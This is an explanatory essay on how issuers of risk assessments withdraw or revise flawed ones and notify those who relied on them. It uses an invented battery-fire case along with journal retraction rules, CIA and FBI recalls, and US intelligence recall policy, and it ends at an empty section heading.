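# Withdrawing a flawed risk assessment and telling every body that relied on it

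## What is withdrawn, and who has relied on it

A risk assessment is one body's written judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is, meant for others to act on. Toxicologists write them about chemicals, engineers about dams, and intelligence agencies about other states' weapons. An evaluation of an AI system is also a risk assessment when someone uses it to judge how dangerous the system is. When an assessment turns out to rest on bad evidence, the body that produced it can withdraw it by formally stating that nobody should rely on it any longer. Scientific journals call this a retraction, and intelligence agencies call it a recall, as when British intelligence withdrew part of its reporting on Iraq in 2003.

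Announcing that a risk assessment is withdrawn is easier than telling everyone who relied on it. By the time an assessment is found to be flawed, other people have usually copied its conclusion into their own documents, and the body that wrote it may not know who has them.

### An invented case

A testing institute assesses a home battery that stores solar power in a cupboard. It concludes that about 2 units in 100,000 will catch fire in a year, and that a fire will normally stay inside the steel casing. It sends the assessment to the battery's maker, which puts the product on sale, and to the energy ministry. An official there writes a briefing for the minister, who is about to announce subsidies for 300,000 units, and says that independent tests point to "about six fires a year nationwide". The building-safety regulator cites the briefing in guidance that lets landlords install the batteries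 in shared hallways. A housing association follows the guidance, and an insurer uses it to set a premium.

The institute is the *issuer*: it produced the assessment and is responsible for it. The maker and the ministry are *recipients*, because the institute sent them the assessment. A *relying body* is any organisation or person that used the assessment in a judgement or decision, whether or not the issuer sent it to them. The five relying bodies here are the maker, the ministry, the regulator, the housing association and the insurer. The briefing and the guidance are *derived products*, which are reports, models, guidelines, briefings or speeches that use the assessment as an input.

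The message in which the institute announces a withdrawal or revision is the *notice*. Its *reach* is the share of relying bodies that received it. If the institute writes only to its two recipients, the reach is two out of five. If the ministry then warns the readers of its briefing, it has sent an *onward notice*, which reaches the regulator and raises the total to three. The housing association and the insurer hear nothing until the regulator warns the readers of its guidance. To learn how far the notices got, the institute would have to run an *effectiveness check*, asking people directly whether the notice arrived and what they did about it.

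American auditing rules are unusually explicit about duties to people who are not on a distribution list. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2905* applies when an auditor signs off a company's accounts and later learns of facts that would have changed the audit report. Everyone the auditor knows is relying on the report, and everyone likely to rely on it, must be told, however they got the report. The company should tell them. If it refuses, the auditor normally tells the company's directors, the regulators and each person known to be relying on the report. The auditor doesn't know the shareholders at large, so it notifies the regulator and asks it to inform them.

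### Four findings that people confuse

Two years later, the institute has reason to recheck its battery figure. It might find any of four things, and the ministry should respond differently to each.

**The estimate has changed.** Fire brigades now have records on batteries older than any that existed when the institute ran its tests, and those records suggest a rate of 5 fires per 100,000. The original assessment was sound given what anyone knew at the time, so the institute issues a *revision*, which changes the assessment but keeps it in force.

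The IPCC (2024), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, does not count this case as an error. Its error protocol covers only mistakes of fact or accuracy that the report's writers could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody may use it to add knowledge that appeared after the report's cut-off date for literature, or to reinterpret what the report already contains. The PCAOB's auditing rule applies to facts that existed at the date of the report, even if the auditor did not know of them then. The battery's cells, for example, might have had a flaw all along that no test of the time could have detected. Under the IPCC's rule this is probably new knowledge, and the old text stands. Under the PCAOB's rule, the auditor has to act if the flaw would have changed the report and people who rely on it would care. The IPCC's rule suits a body that writes a fresh assessment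 every cycle. For a one-off assessment the PCAOB's rule looks better, since the housing association has the same fire risk in its hallways whether or not the institute could have known.

**The text contains a mistake, but the conclusion stands.** The institute reported testing 1,200 units when it had tested 1,020, but it used the right number in its calculation. It issues a correction, which is also a kind of revision. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* describes an erratum as the repair of a small, isolated portion of an otherwise reliable article. A pure example is in the US National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026), where the academies corrected wrong first names in some references and left the content unchanged.

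The issuer usually decides whether the conclusion stands, which is a problem because the issuer wants it to. In *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks*, the sociologist Philip Cohen (2025) gives an example of how much the label "correction" can cover. He says the *American Sociological Review* has issued two corrections for coding errors since 2000, and that the results changed and only some of the hypotheses held up. The National Academies published a report on the subject in November 2026, which I know only from UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*. According to that account, the report's panel thinks it inappropriate to resist a retraction by arguing that a flaw in one part leaves the overall conclusion untouched, because a problem in one element can cast doubt on the others. A misprinted count would not cast such doubt, but a faulty instrument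 that fed one of six results tables might, and the issuer should have to show that the other five are unaffected.

**The evidence or the method cannot support the conclusion.** The institute discovers that the oven in which it stressed the batteries ran far below the temperature on its dial, so no unit met the test conditions. It now has no evidence for the figure of 2 in 100,000, and this calls for a withdrawal. *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a guide from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), takes its definition of retraction from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. The definition applies to articles so flawed that their findings and conclusions "cannot be relied upon", whether or not those findings are true.

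**The conclusion is false.** To establish this, the institute needs evidence about batteries, whereas evidence about its oven was enough to justify a withdrawal. It repairs the oven, repeats the tests and gets 40 fires per 100,000, or 120 a year across the subsidy scheme. It must then withdraw the old assessment and report the new result. The ministry should do more than look for a better source, because it now has positive grounds to stop the subsidies.

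Months can pass between learning that the oven was faulty and learning the true fire rate, and there is a strong case for telling people before the true rate is known. The PCAOB tells auditors that if working out the effect of new facts will take a prolonged investigation, and the accounts appear to need revising, the company should immediately tell people not to rely on the old accounts and that revised ones will follow.

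When it is still unclear whether an article is flawed, a journal can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers but leaves the article in force. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE advises editors to issue one when concerns are credible enough to warrant alerting readers but there is too little information to choose between a correction and a retraction.

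The label on a notice is a poor guide to which of these has happened. CSE notes that some journals use "erratum" or "withdrawal" for a retraction. A relying body that receives a notice headed "correction" should read it to find out whether the conclusion still stands.

### Why a withdrawn assessment may still be right

Suppose that before any tests the ministry's engineers thought it 60% likely that the battery was safe enough to subsidise, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose also that a properly heated test passes 95% of safe designs and 5% of unsafe ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 95/5, or 19, which raises them to 28.5 to 1. The engineers would then be about 97% confident that the battery was safe enough.

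An oven that never gets hot passes every design, good or bad. A pass from it multiplies the odds by 1, so the engineers should return to their original 60%. They should not drop to 3%, as they might if they mistook the withdrawal for an announcement that the battery is dangerous. Staying at 97% because nobody has proved the figure wrong would also be a mistake, and in practice it is probably the more tempting one, since it requires no work.

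The reason for the withdrawal can shift the engineers' confidence somewhat. If someone at the institute invented the readings, the real ones were probably unwelcome, and the engineers' confidence should fall below 60%. Other grounds have little or no bearing on whether a result is true. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists plagiarism, duplicate publication and authorship that nobody can verify, and a plagiarised result can be accurate. For a related reason, the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* recommends that editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from the institution's investigation of who did what, and with what intent.

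A body that relied on the assessment needs to ask what it would have decided had it never seen it. The regulator may have had other evidence about hallway fires, in which case its guidance might survive, but it has to check that this evidence doesn't come from the same assessment. A regulator with the institute's assessment, the ministry's briefing and the maker's sales brochure could easily count three sources when the briefing and brochure both rest on the assessment. Formal reviews of evidence need the same check. Under COPE's criteria, as Science Editor summarises them, a review can be retracted if its conclusions depend on content that others have since corrected or retracted.

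### Why the original travels further than the withdrawal

Every relying body has, by definition, already received the original in some form. None of them starts with the withdrawal notice, which has to reach each one by the same route. In the battery chain, the institute's figure reached the ministry, the regulator and the housing association. Suppose that every link in that chain is fairly conscientious and passes the notice on 80% of the time. The ministry then gets it with probability 0.8, the regulator with 0.64 and the housing association with about 0.51.

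The best numbers on this come from science. Caitlin Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, a set of slides for the National Academies, reported that about 5% of citations to retracted publications acknowledge the retraction. This doesn't measure how many citing authors knew of the retraction, because an author can know and not mention it. Still, the figure is low for a field where notices are mostly public and databases exist to share them. An assessment that circulates privately has no such system, but its issuer may have a short list of recipients to telephone, which could help a good deal in reaching at least those who received it directly.

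The simplest part of the problem is that the institute can mark or delete the file on its own website, but not the PDF in the ministry's shared folder. Deleting the original without notice can make matters worse. NISO observes that people are more likely to keep citing retracted work when its publisher withdrew it "silently", and a reader who finds a dead link can't tell whether the assessment was withdrawn or the website was redesigned.

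Quotation also makes it hard to trace who has relied on the assessment. The ministry's briefing mentions "independent tests" and "six fires a year" but not the institute's name or the figure of 2 in 100,000, so a search for the assessment's title or that figure would miss it. The regulator cites the briefing in good faith and has no way to tell that the institute's notice concerns it.

Spoken briefings leave even less of a record. If the official gives the minister the gist in a car on the way to the announcement, there is no document to correct and no distribution list to check, but the minister still remembers hearing that the batteries are safe.

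When the official who wrote the briefing moves to another department, the notice goes to a successor who has never heard of the assessment and files the notice away. Issuers forget too. The journal *Science* approved corrections to two papers but never posted them. By the time STAT looked into it for *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023), the journal's emails from the period had been deleted under a five-year retention policy. The current staff could not establish what had gone wrong, according to the journal's account in the Los Angeles Times' *We're retracting two papers from Stanford's outgoing president* (2023).

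Delay makes all of this worse, because the original keeps spreading while the issuer decides what to do. Retraction Watch data reported by UA.News show an average of almost 2.4 years between a paper's publication and its retraction. *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) says its writers' correction took nearly two years to appear, by which time other authors had cited the flawed study 98 times and several policy reports had drawn on it. The writers are a party to that dispute, but the sequence is familiar.

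A gap in the division of labour underlies these mechanisms. Someone at the institute had the job of sending out the assessment, and someone at the ministry had the job of writing the briefing, but usually nobody has the job of telling recipients that the assessment has been withdrawn. Volunteering to do it also brings little reward. The Jakarta Post's contributors write that research careers depend on new papers and that admitting an error puts a reputation at risk. The National Academies call for authors, editors, publishers, funders, institutions, reviewers and readers to share responsibility. This is fair in principle, but unless someone writes down who does what, each party can assume that another has sent the notice.

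### The six steps of a withdrawal

1. The issuer decides whether the fault requires a withdrawal or only a revision, and settles who has the authority to make that decision.
2. It writes a notice that tells readers what they should stop relying on, and attaches the notice to the original.
3. It traces the relying bodies, including those to which it never sent the assessment.
4. It makes sure that the notice gets past the staff of ministers, agency heads and other senior readers to the people themselves.
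5. The authors of derived products correct them and send onward notices, while the bodies that took decisions on the strength of the assessment look at those decisions again.
6. The issuer runs an effectiveness check, and follows up wherever the notice did not arrive or nobody acted on it.

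## Deciding whether to withdraw, and who may decide

Suppose a technician tells the institute's director that the dial on the oven looks wrong. Nobody has measured the oven's true temperature yet, and a full recheck will take three months. The institute can immediately warn recipients that the assessment is in doubt, but leave the assessment in force during the investigation. If the institute already knows that the fault is minor, it can revise the assessment. Or it can withdraw the assessment now and reissue it later if the oven turns out to have been fine.

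### The criteria that journals use

Journal editors face the same choice. The current guidance for them is in COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the third version, which appeared on 4 September 2025 alongside separate guidance on expressions of concern. Science Editor condenses the two documents into criteria for each response:

| Response | When an editor should choose it |
|---|---|
| Correction | The error is small, has nothing to do with misconduct and leaves the conclusions standing. |
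| Expression of concern | The concerns are significant and credible but the evidence is inconclusive; or an institution is still investigating, or has declined to; or the authors cannot immediately supply information the editor asked for; or nobody can now repair a breach of policy, for example because the data no longer exist. |
| Retraction | There is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, fabricated or misrepresented; or clear evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism, unethical research, compromised peer review or a major undisclosed conflict of interest; or nobody can verify the authorship; or the article is a review whose conclusions rest on corrected or retracted work. |

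By these criteria, an oven that only might have run cold calls for an expression of concern.

Some of these criteria suit a risk assessment better than others. COPE says retraction exists to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Since a plagiarised result can still be accurate, an issuer could reasonably handle plagiarism by correcting the authorship. An undisclosed conflict of interest is more serious. If the battery's maker had been paying the technician who ran the tests, the ministry would have good reason to doubt the readings.

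The treatment of missing data also needs changing. If the institute has scrapped the oven and can never establish how hot it got, a journal could publish an expression of concern and take no further action. Retraction Watch notes that COPE still allows such a notice to be permanent, as an alternative to clearing, correcting or retracting the article. But a regulator still has to decide whether to allow batteries in hallways, and permanent doubt does little to help it decide. If the issuer of a safety assessment can no longer vouch for the evidence, it should probably withdraw the assessment.

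COPE wants a retraction as soon as the editor is confident that the article is seriously flawed, and an expression of concern if reaching that point will take several months or so. Editors shouldn't wait for uncooperative authors or for a university to finish its own inquiry. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher whose work has led to many retractions, told Retraction Watch that this guidance is still too vague, and that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, replied that cases vary too much for a fixed deadline. That is fair for investigations, but Grey was talking about the time after the decision, when cases vary much less.

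### What waiting costs

While the institute investigates, people keep making decisions based on an assessment that may be flawed. But if it withdraws a sound assessment, they stop doing something useful for no reason.

Suppose the ministry is subsidising 10,000 battery installations a month, and a warning would halve that number. If the assessment is unsound, every battery installed during the three-month recheck will need a €400 follow-up visit, so saying nothing until the recheck is finished would cost €12 million. If the assessment is sound, stopping installations for those three months would cost €2 million in idle workers, and a formal withdrawal would add another €2 million because the regulator would have to rewrite its guidance twice and some buyers would never come back. The director thinks there is a 25% chance that the assessment is unsound.

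| Action during the recheck | Cost if unsound | Cost if sound | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | €12m | €0 | €3m |
| Warn | €6m | €1m | €2.25m |
| Withdraw | €0 | €4m | €3m |

If the probability *p* that the assessment is unsound is 25%, silence and withdrawal cost the same and a warning costs less. For any *p*, the costs in millions of euros are 12*p* for silence, 6*p* + (1 − *p*) for a warning and 4(1 − *p*) for a withdrawal. Silence is cheapest when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. A warning is cheapest between 1/7 and 1/3, and above 1/3 the institute should withdraw the assessment.

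So the institute should withdraw the assessment even if it thinks the assessment is probably sound. This standard is lower than COPE's "clear evidence" because here a missed error does three times as much harm as a mistaken withdrawal. A journal might consider a mistaken withdrawal more harmful, since a retraction can damage a career and many articles never lead anyone to install anything.

The decision depends heavily on how long the recheck takes. If the institute could test the oven in a week, only about 2,300 batteries would be installed in that time, and staying silent would cost some €0.9 million even if the oven had been cold. A mistaken withdrawal would still cost more than €2 million, so in that case the institute should test first. However, the table leaves out the fires. At a true rate of 40 per 100,000 a year, 30,000 batteries installed steadily over three months would cause one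 or two fires before the recheck ended, and including their cost would lower both thresholds.

The institute would pay very little of the €12 million. The ministry, the landlords and the tenants bear the cost of waiting, while a withdrawal would embarrass the institute. An issuer that considers only its own interests will therefore wait too long, as American intelligence agencies did with Curveball, an Iraqi informant who had made up his account of mobile weapons laboratories.

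### Who should decide

The people who wrote an assessment know its weak points best and have the most to lose by admitting them. Their managers are a little further from the work but share their reputation, and may have a client to please. An outside reviewer has less to lose but knows less about the details, and can only recommend withdrawal unless given the power to order it. A political superior can overrule an agency that refuses to admit a mistake, but may also want to get rid of an inconvenient conclusion.

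COPE gives the final decision to the journal's editor. The publisher may investigate, make recommendations and sign the notice, but it doesn't decide, because its business interests might influence the result. If the editor has a conflict of interest, the decision should go to someone else. Authors can't veto the decision. *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, from the publishing platform JAMS, says editors should seek wording that the authors can accept, and go ahead without undue delay if they can't get it.

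An editor did not write the article and usually doesn't care much whether its conclusion is true. A testing institute may have nobody that independent, and it would be better to appoint someone before the first dispute. A head of quality who didn't run the tests and has no dealings with the battery's maker might be suitable.

Most of the incentives described so far lead issuers to withdraw too few assessments. But a government can also withdraw a sound assessment to suppress it. Critics have alleged this in two American cases, and the allegation is better supported in one than in the other.

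### The CIA withdrawals of February 2026

On 20 February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 of the agency's analytic reports withdrawn or substantially revised. The agency withdrew 17 outright and pulled two for revision, according to The Independent's *Trump's CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports*, which cites the Washington Post. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of presidential appointees, had selected the 19 after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. Ratcliffe's deputy, Michael Ellis, then led an internal review that reached the same conclusion.

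The CIA (2026) said that the reports fell short of its analytic standards and "failed to be independent of political consideration". It published redacted versions of three, which dealt with pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), the economic effects of contraceptive shortages during the pandemic (2020), and women who radicalise and recruit people for white extremist movements (2021). A senior official told journalists anonymously that the reports covered subjects inappropriate for the agency and that some relied on biased sources. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and said he had been sending back such reports for years because they contained no intelligence.

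Only some of these complaints are grounds for withdrawal. Biased sources can make a finding unreliable, but a report on contraceptive supplies may be accurate even if the subject is inappropriate and wastes an analyst's time. If Cotton is right about the value of such reports, his objection is a good reason to commission fewer of them, but not to stop believing the existing ones.

In its public statement, the CIA did not identify a bad source or a mistaken judgement in any of the three reports, and it did not give the titles of the other 16. Recipients inside the government may have received a fuller explanation. Without one, a body that had used the 2021 report would know to stop relying on it but not which of its own conclusions to recheck first.

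Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, objected mainly to who had made the decision. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he agreed that analytic integrity deserves serious attention but said that intelligence professionals must judge it. He thought the board may advise, but that people will lose confidence in all analysis if political appointees appear to dictate which analysis is acceptable.

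In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Joseph Stabile (2026) finds the analysis strong in the report on women in white extremist movements. The report draws mainly on public sources and describes women taking on newer roles in propaganda and recruitment. Stabile points to Dallas Humber, an American who recruited and produced propaganda for the Terrorgram Collective, a terrorist group, and was sentenced to 30 years in 2025. He also notes that two organisations at the centre of the report, National Action and the Nordic Resistance Movement, appear in the first Trump administration's 2018 counterterrorism strategy, which makes it harder to dismiss the report as a product of Biden-era politics.

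Stabile, an open critic of the administration, links the withdrawal to what he describes as its embrace of white supremacist rhetoric. This is an inference about motive that can't be confirmed or ruled out from the report's text. Humber's conviction is evidence that the report's conclusion was right, but a badly sourced report can also reach the right conclusion. Stabile's more relevant evidence is that former officials who read the redacted reports found no sign of bias or poor method. He relays this second-hand, and the redactions limit what those officials could check. Still, the CIA has published no specific fault, so on the public record the case for withdrawing this report is weak. Almost nothing is public about the 16 reports that the agency has kept back.

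The CIA called the board's review independent, and the board was independent of the analysts, which is useful when authors are defensive. But according to Stabile, its members included Devin Nunes, a former Republican congressman who made his name disputing intelligence findings on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and Katie Miller, a former official in the administration. A reviewer must also be independent of anyone who stands to gain from the withdrawal, and presidential appointees are not independent in that way when the reports are politically awkward for the president.

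### The FBI's recall of the Albany report

On 25 September 2020 the FBI's field office in Albany, New York, sent out an Intelligence Information Report. Such reports contain raw intelligence, passing on what a source said so that others can test it. A confidential source had claimed that the Chinese government was sending counterfeit US driving licences to sympathisers in the United States to create tens of thousands of fraudulent postal votes for Joe Biden. FBI headquarters ordered the report's recall the same day.

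The allegation remains uncorroborated. Even the outlet that broke the story in 2025 called the report an "uncorroborated advisory", in an article that AMAC reposted as *FBI asked spy agencies to destroy intel on alleged China plot* (2025). Kash Patel, by then the FBI's director, called the allegations "substantiated". The evidence usually cited for this is a series of customs seizures at Chicago's O'Hare airport, where officers found 19,888 counterfeit licences in the first half of 2020, mostly in shipments from Hong Kong and China. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that most were for college-age customers, and that it wasn't clear how anyone could use a fake licence to cast a postal vote. The seizures therefore provide very little evidence of a plot to rig an election, although they are good evidence of a trade in fake licences.

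In a declassified report quoted in DW's *Fact check* (2026), American intelligence agencies found no indication that any foreign actor had tried to alter voter registration or the casting of ballots in 2020. The White House released more records in July 2026, and Associated Press' *Trump says these documents prove his false claims of election fraud* (2026) found no evidence in them that China had manipulated the vote. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who obtained the Albany files, makes a more limited claim than Patel. In a Senate speech that July, he repeated his view that the FBI should have investigated until it knew whether the allegation was true or "just smoke and mirrors" (Grassley, 2026, *Grassley Highlights Wray FBI’s Failure to Fully Investigate 2020 Election Concerns*).

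A recall can be improper even when the recalled report is wrong. In a letter to Patel, Grassley (2025) quotes a recall notice that gave one reason, which was that the FBI wanted to interview the source again. The notice also told recipients to destroy all copies and remove the report from their computers.

The emails that Grassley released in 2025 contain further reasons. The day before the report went out, then FBI director Christopher Wray told a Senate committee that the bureau had not historically seen any coordinated national voter fraud in a major election, by post or otherwise. In its covering letter, the FBI (2025) told Grassley that one reason cited for not releasing the report was that it would "contradict Director Wray's testimony". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Bombshell Records Showing FBI Headquarters Interfered* quotes an email from an Albany analyst who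 objected at the time. The analyst thought it dangerous to withhold information because of its political implications, and didn't think a field office should check whether its intelligence agreed with the director.

The FBI's letter lists the conflict with Wray's testimony as one of several reasons, though the committee's press release treats it as the FBI's stated reason. Headquarters also said that the report wasn't authoritative, had no further substantiation and might be foreign disinformation. These are serious concerns about a claim from a single source less than six weeks before an election. IANS's *US Spy Agencies Split Over China’s Alleged 2020 Election Meddling* (2026) describes weeks of internal argument over the report's sourcing and credibility. The letter also comes from an FBI under new leadership, whose director had already said publicly that the allegations were substantiated.

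Headquarters could have had honest doubts about the source and also wanted to spare its director embarrassment, and the published records don't establish which mattered more. Avoiding embarrassment should not affect the decision, because what Wray told the Senate is not evidence about whether the source was right. The two accounts may not have contradicted each other anyway, since Wray was talking about what the FBI had seen in the past and the source was describing a plot in progress.

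The FBI's handling of the report after the recall is harder to defend. Agents did interview the source again, and the source gave further details that supported the original report, so the reason given in the recall notice no longer applied. Headquarters could have reissued the report with a warning about its sourcing, or withdrawn it for good on the grounds that nobody could substantiate it. It decided against reissuing, and nothing in the FBI's letter or the committee's release suggests that it sent recipients a second notice. The temporary recall thus became permanent without a public explanation. COPE's rules on expressions of concern, by contrast, list ways for an editor to close the matter.

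Headquarters also began requiring field offices to clear all raw reporting about the election with it first. Staff in Albany had warned against making the FBI the sole gatekeeper, because other agencies would lose the chance to confirm or discredit what the field offices had heard. A prominent warning on the report would have addressed much of the danger of spreading an unconfirmed claim, while still letting other agencies investigate it.

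### Whether to destroy the original

There are decent reasons to ask recipients to destroy a withdrawn assessment. Someone may find a copy in a shared folder two years later and never see the withdrawal notice. An intelligence report may also endanger its source for as long as copies exist.

A recipient that deletes every copy of a withdrawn assessment can no longer compare its own reports with the original to find what it borrowed. If the ministry deletes the institute's assessment, an official may not realise that "six fires a year" came from it. Deletion also makes it hard to check whether the withdrawal was justified, and impossible to reinstate the assessment if it proves sound.

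In the Albany case the FBI kept the original in Sentinel, its case-management system, which is the main reason anyone can argue about the recall today. Grassley asked how an order to destroy copies was consistent with federal law on preserving records. The FBI replied that it knew of no violation, since the approved rules let it take recalled reports out of circulation and don't require it to keep them permanently. If that is right, later investigators can't count on finding the original of a recalled report.

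Some journals restrict deletion. *Corrections and Retraction*, the policy of JARCS, a University of Tehran journal, allows an article to be removed only in exceptional circumstances, such as defamation, a breach of legal rights or an immediate and serious risk to public health. An agency with secrets to protect needs tighter control over copies. It could keep one marked copy under restricted access and ask recipients to remove the text from their working files, but keep its reference number and a list of the documents in which they used it. This would address the concern about stray copies while still letting recipients trace the error.

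### Guarding against suppression

An issuer should state grounds that others can test by naming the evidence that failed and the conclusions that depended on it. General criteria are easier to apply selectively. If the CIA withdrew reports because their sources were biased, it should also have withdrawn reports with equally biased sources whose conclusions the White House liked. The board looked at hundreds of reports, so it could have stated its criteria and shown how the other reports compared against them. Where the details are secret, the agency can show them to a congressional committee or an inspector with the right clearance.

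The notice should also name the person who made the decision. The CIA did this properly when Ratcliffe publicly took responsibility and the agency said who had advised him. In the Albany case, the public didn't learn for almost five years that the request had come from officials at headquarters, including Nikki Floris, a deputy assistant director in the Counterintelligence Division. Minutes before the order arrived, an Albany official had written that there was "no reason to recall at this point".

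That official needed to be able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command that gave the order. COPE recommends something similar for batch retractions, in which a journal retracts many articles because of organised fraud. Authors who had no part in the fraud should be able to get a fresh review before the notices appear. For a risk assessment, the warning should go out before any appeal, because otherwise a stubborn author could keep a dangerous figure in use for months. Someone who neither wrote the assessment nor ordered its withdrawal should hear the appeal. Outsiders who think an issuer is wrongly refusing to withdraw an assessment should also be able to appeal.

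If the dispute is over how to interpret sound evidence, the issuer may not need to withdraw the assessment. The intelligence agencies' report on the 2020 election, declassified in 2021, concluded with high confidence that China had considered trying to influence the result and decided against it. The national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed, and the report included his view that China had tried to undermine Trump's chances, mainly through social media and official statements. *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, the 2020 election and what documents show* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) reports that Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, sided with the dissenter. Because the report included both judgements, readers could compare them.

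## Writing the notice and attaching it to the original

In February 2002 the Defense HUMINT Service, which gathered intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon, interviewed a man referred to it by the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile biological weapons laboratories to evade inspectors. Defense HUMINT sent this claim to other agencies in a single report.

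The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon concluded that he had made it up. On their advice, Defense HUMINT issued a "fabrication notice" in May, warning that the source was unreliable, and senior policymakers heard the same. But in July analysts began using the report again. It contributed to the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, and to the President's Daily Brief, the digest the president receives each morning. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used it to support his speech to the UN Security Council, though nobody had told him that one of his sources was a known fabricator.

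### A warning about the source, and none on the report

President George W. Bush appointed the Silberman-Robb Commission to find out why the agencies had been so wrong about Iraq. Its *Case Study* (2005) attributes this episode mostly to poor record-keeping. Defense HUMINT had warned people about the man but had never recalled his report. It had no procedure for reissuing a discredited source's earlier reports with a warning, and it did not link the notice to the report electronically. As a result, an analyst who opened the report in July saw no sign of the notice.

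To avoid the mistake, that analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that this report came from this man. Intelligence reports protect their sources, so the text doesn't always make it obvious who the source is.

Even people who knew about the notice could fail to connect it to the information it covered. One of them, a Defense HUMINT division chief, attended both meetings at which officials went through Powell's draft, on 2 and 3 February, and said nothing. He later said he hadn't realised that the information under discussion came from the INC source. The commission blamed Defense HUMINT for not reviewing the material before the meetings. That seems fair, but a recall printed across the top of the report would have made the review much less necessary.

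The consequences of this one error were probably small. The CIA later judged that the INC source and a second fabricator with INC links had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, and the claim about mobile laboratories rested mainly on Curveball. But the INC source was one of three people whose reports seemed to confirm Curveball's account, so a reader of the estimate would have thought the claim better supported than it was.

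Another of those three took back his story in October 2003, some 17 months after the fabrication notice. Defense HUMINT circulated a new report in which he flatly contradicted what he had said in 2001. Defense HUMINT never recalled or corrected the 2001 report, according to *Case Study*, so anyone who found only that report would still have believed it.

The battery institute could easily repeat this mistake by writing to the ministry that "oven 3 was faulty between January and June". This is true and identifies the cause, but the ministry doesn't know which assessments involved oven 3. The institute knows or can find out, so it should identify them itself and send a notice about each one.

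### The rules that American agencies now follow

By the time the commission reported, Defense HUMINT had begun to reissue a fabricator's reports with the notice attached. In August 2005 John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, signed a memorandum that set common rules for all the agencies. His office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), replaced it, apparently in 2020, with Intelligence Community Policy Memorandum 200 (01), *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products*. The new memorandum is only three pages long and keeps the provisions of the 2005 one, most of which would also suit an issuer that has no secrets.

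Agencies may use only five terms to label a notice. The memorandum explicitly bans "fabrication notice", "burn notice", "correction", "cancellation" and "reissue". The examples in the right-hand column apply the permitted terms to the battery assessment.

| Term | When an agency uses it | Battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative revision | A change leaves the substance as it was, such as a fixed misspelling. | The maker's name has a letter missing. |
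| Substantive revision | A change affects the substance but does not invalidate the product. | A paragraph gives the wrong number of units tested. |
| Administrative recall | The agency withdraws the product for a significant technical, legal or policy reason unrelated to its substance. | The assessment reveals the maker's trade secrets. |
| Substantive recall | The agency has serious worries about whether the facts are right, the source can be trusted or the analysis holds up. | The oven ran cold. |
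| FISA-compliance recall | The agency withdraws the product to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. | None. |

The split between administrative and substantive recalls is the most useful part of this scheme. Both require readers to stop using a product, but only a substantive recall gives them a reason to doubt it. If the institute withdrew its assessment because of the trade secrets, the ministry would have to take the document out of circulation but could still believe the battery was probably safe.

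The CIA's February 2026 announcement described the "official retraction or substantive revision" of 19 products. "Retraction" is not one of the five terms, so the public can't tell which kind of recall the 17 withdrawn reports received. The complaint about analytic standards suggests a substantive recall, but the complaint that the subjects were inappropriate for the agency suggests an administrative one. The agency may have used the right labels internally, since the rule covers notices to recipients, not press releases.

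The scheme has no term for a product that is still under investigation. A journal that is still investigating a paper can publish an expression of concern. An American agency can recall the product, since "significant concerns" are enough for a recall, or it can add a warning to the text as a substantive revision. An agency that wants to interview a source again, as the FBI did in the Albany case, would probably do better to revise the product. A separate label for doubtful products would make that choice easier to see.

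The memorandum requires a notice's subject line to begin with the label, followed by as much of the original title as possible. The text must give the original's full title and date, and where possible the notice reuses the original's serial number, so that a search for the number finds both. Each product gets its own notice, which must go to every recipient of the original. This can be a lot of work for the issuer. Defense HUMINT had circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball, so recalling them under this rule would take almost 100 notices. Without separate notices, every reader in every agency would have to work out which reports were his.

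Each notice must also include the reason for the revision or recall, what recipients are expected to do, and a contact who can explain further. In a FISA-compliance recall, recipients must remove the product and take steps to prevent its further use.

Recipients have wider duties here than in most other fields. Each agency must be able to identify quickly any of its own products that incorporate, repeat or are based on something another agency has revised or recalled. It must then promptly send an onward notice to the readers of each affected product, especially if the change undermines the original. Under this rule, the October 2002 estimate would have needed an onward notice warning its readers about the INC source, whether or not they were on Defense HUMINT's list.

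Agencies must also contribute to a central database of revised and recalled products, where users can look up a report before relying on it. Every agency must put a named person or office in charge of making sure that notices go out promptly and that people act on them. ODNI's deputy director for mission integration monitors the whole system.

These rules would have prevented much of what went wrong in 2002, but they are weakest on the point that caused the trouble. Agencies "shall" use the five terms, notify recipients and search their own products, but they only "should" link the notice electronically to the original "whenever possible". A reader who opens an unlinked copy and doesn't check the database is no better off than the analysts were in July 2002. ODNI also sets no deadline in days and doesn't say how the responsible person should find out whether recipients acted on a notice.

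### A format that computers can read

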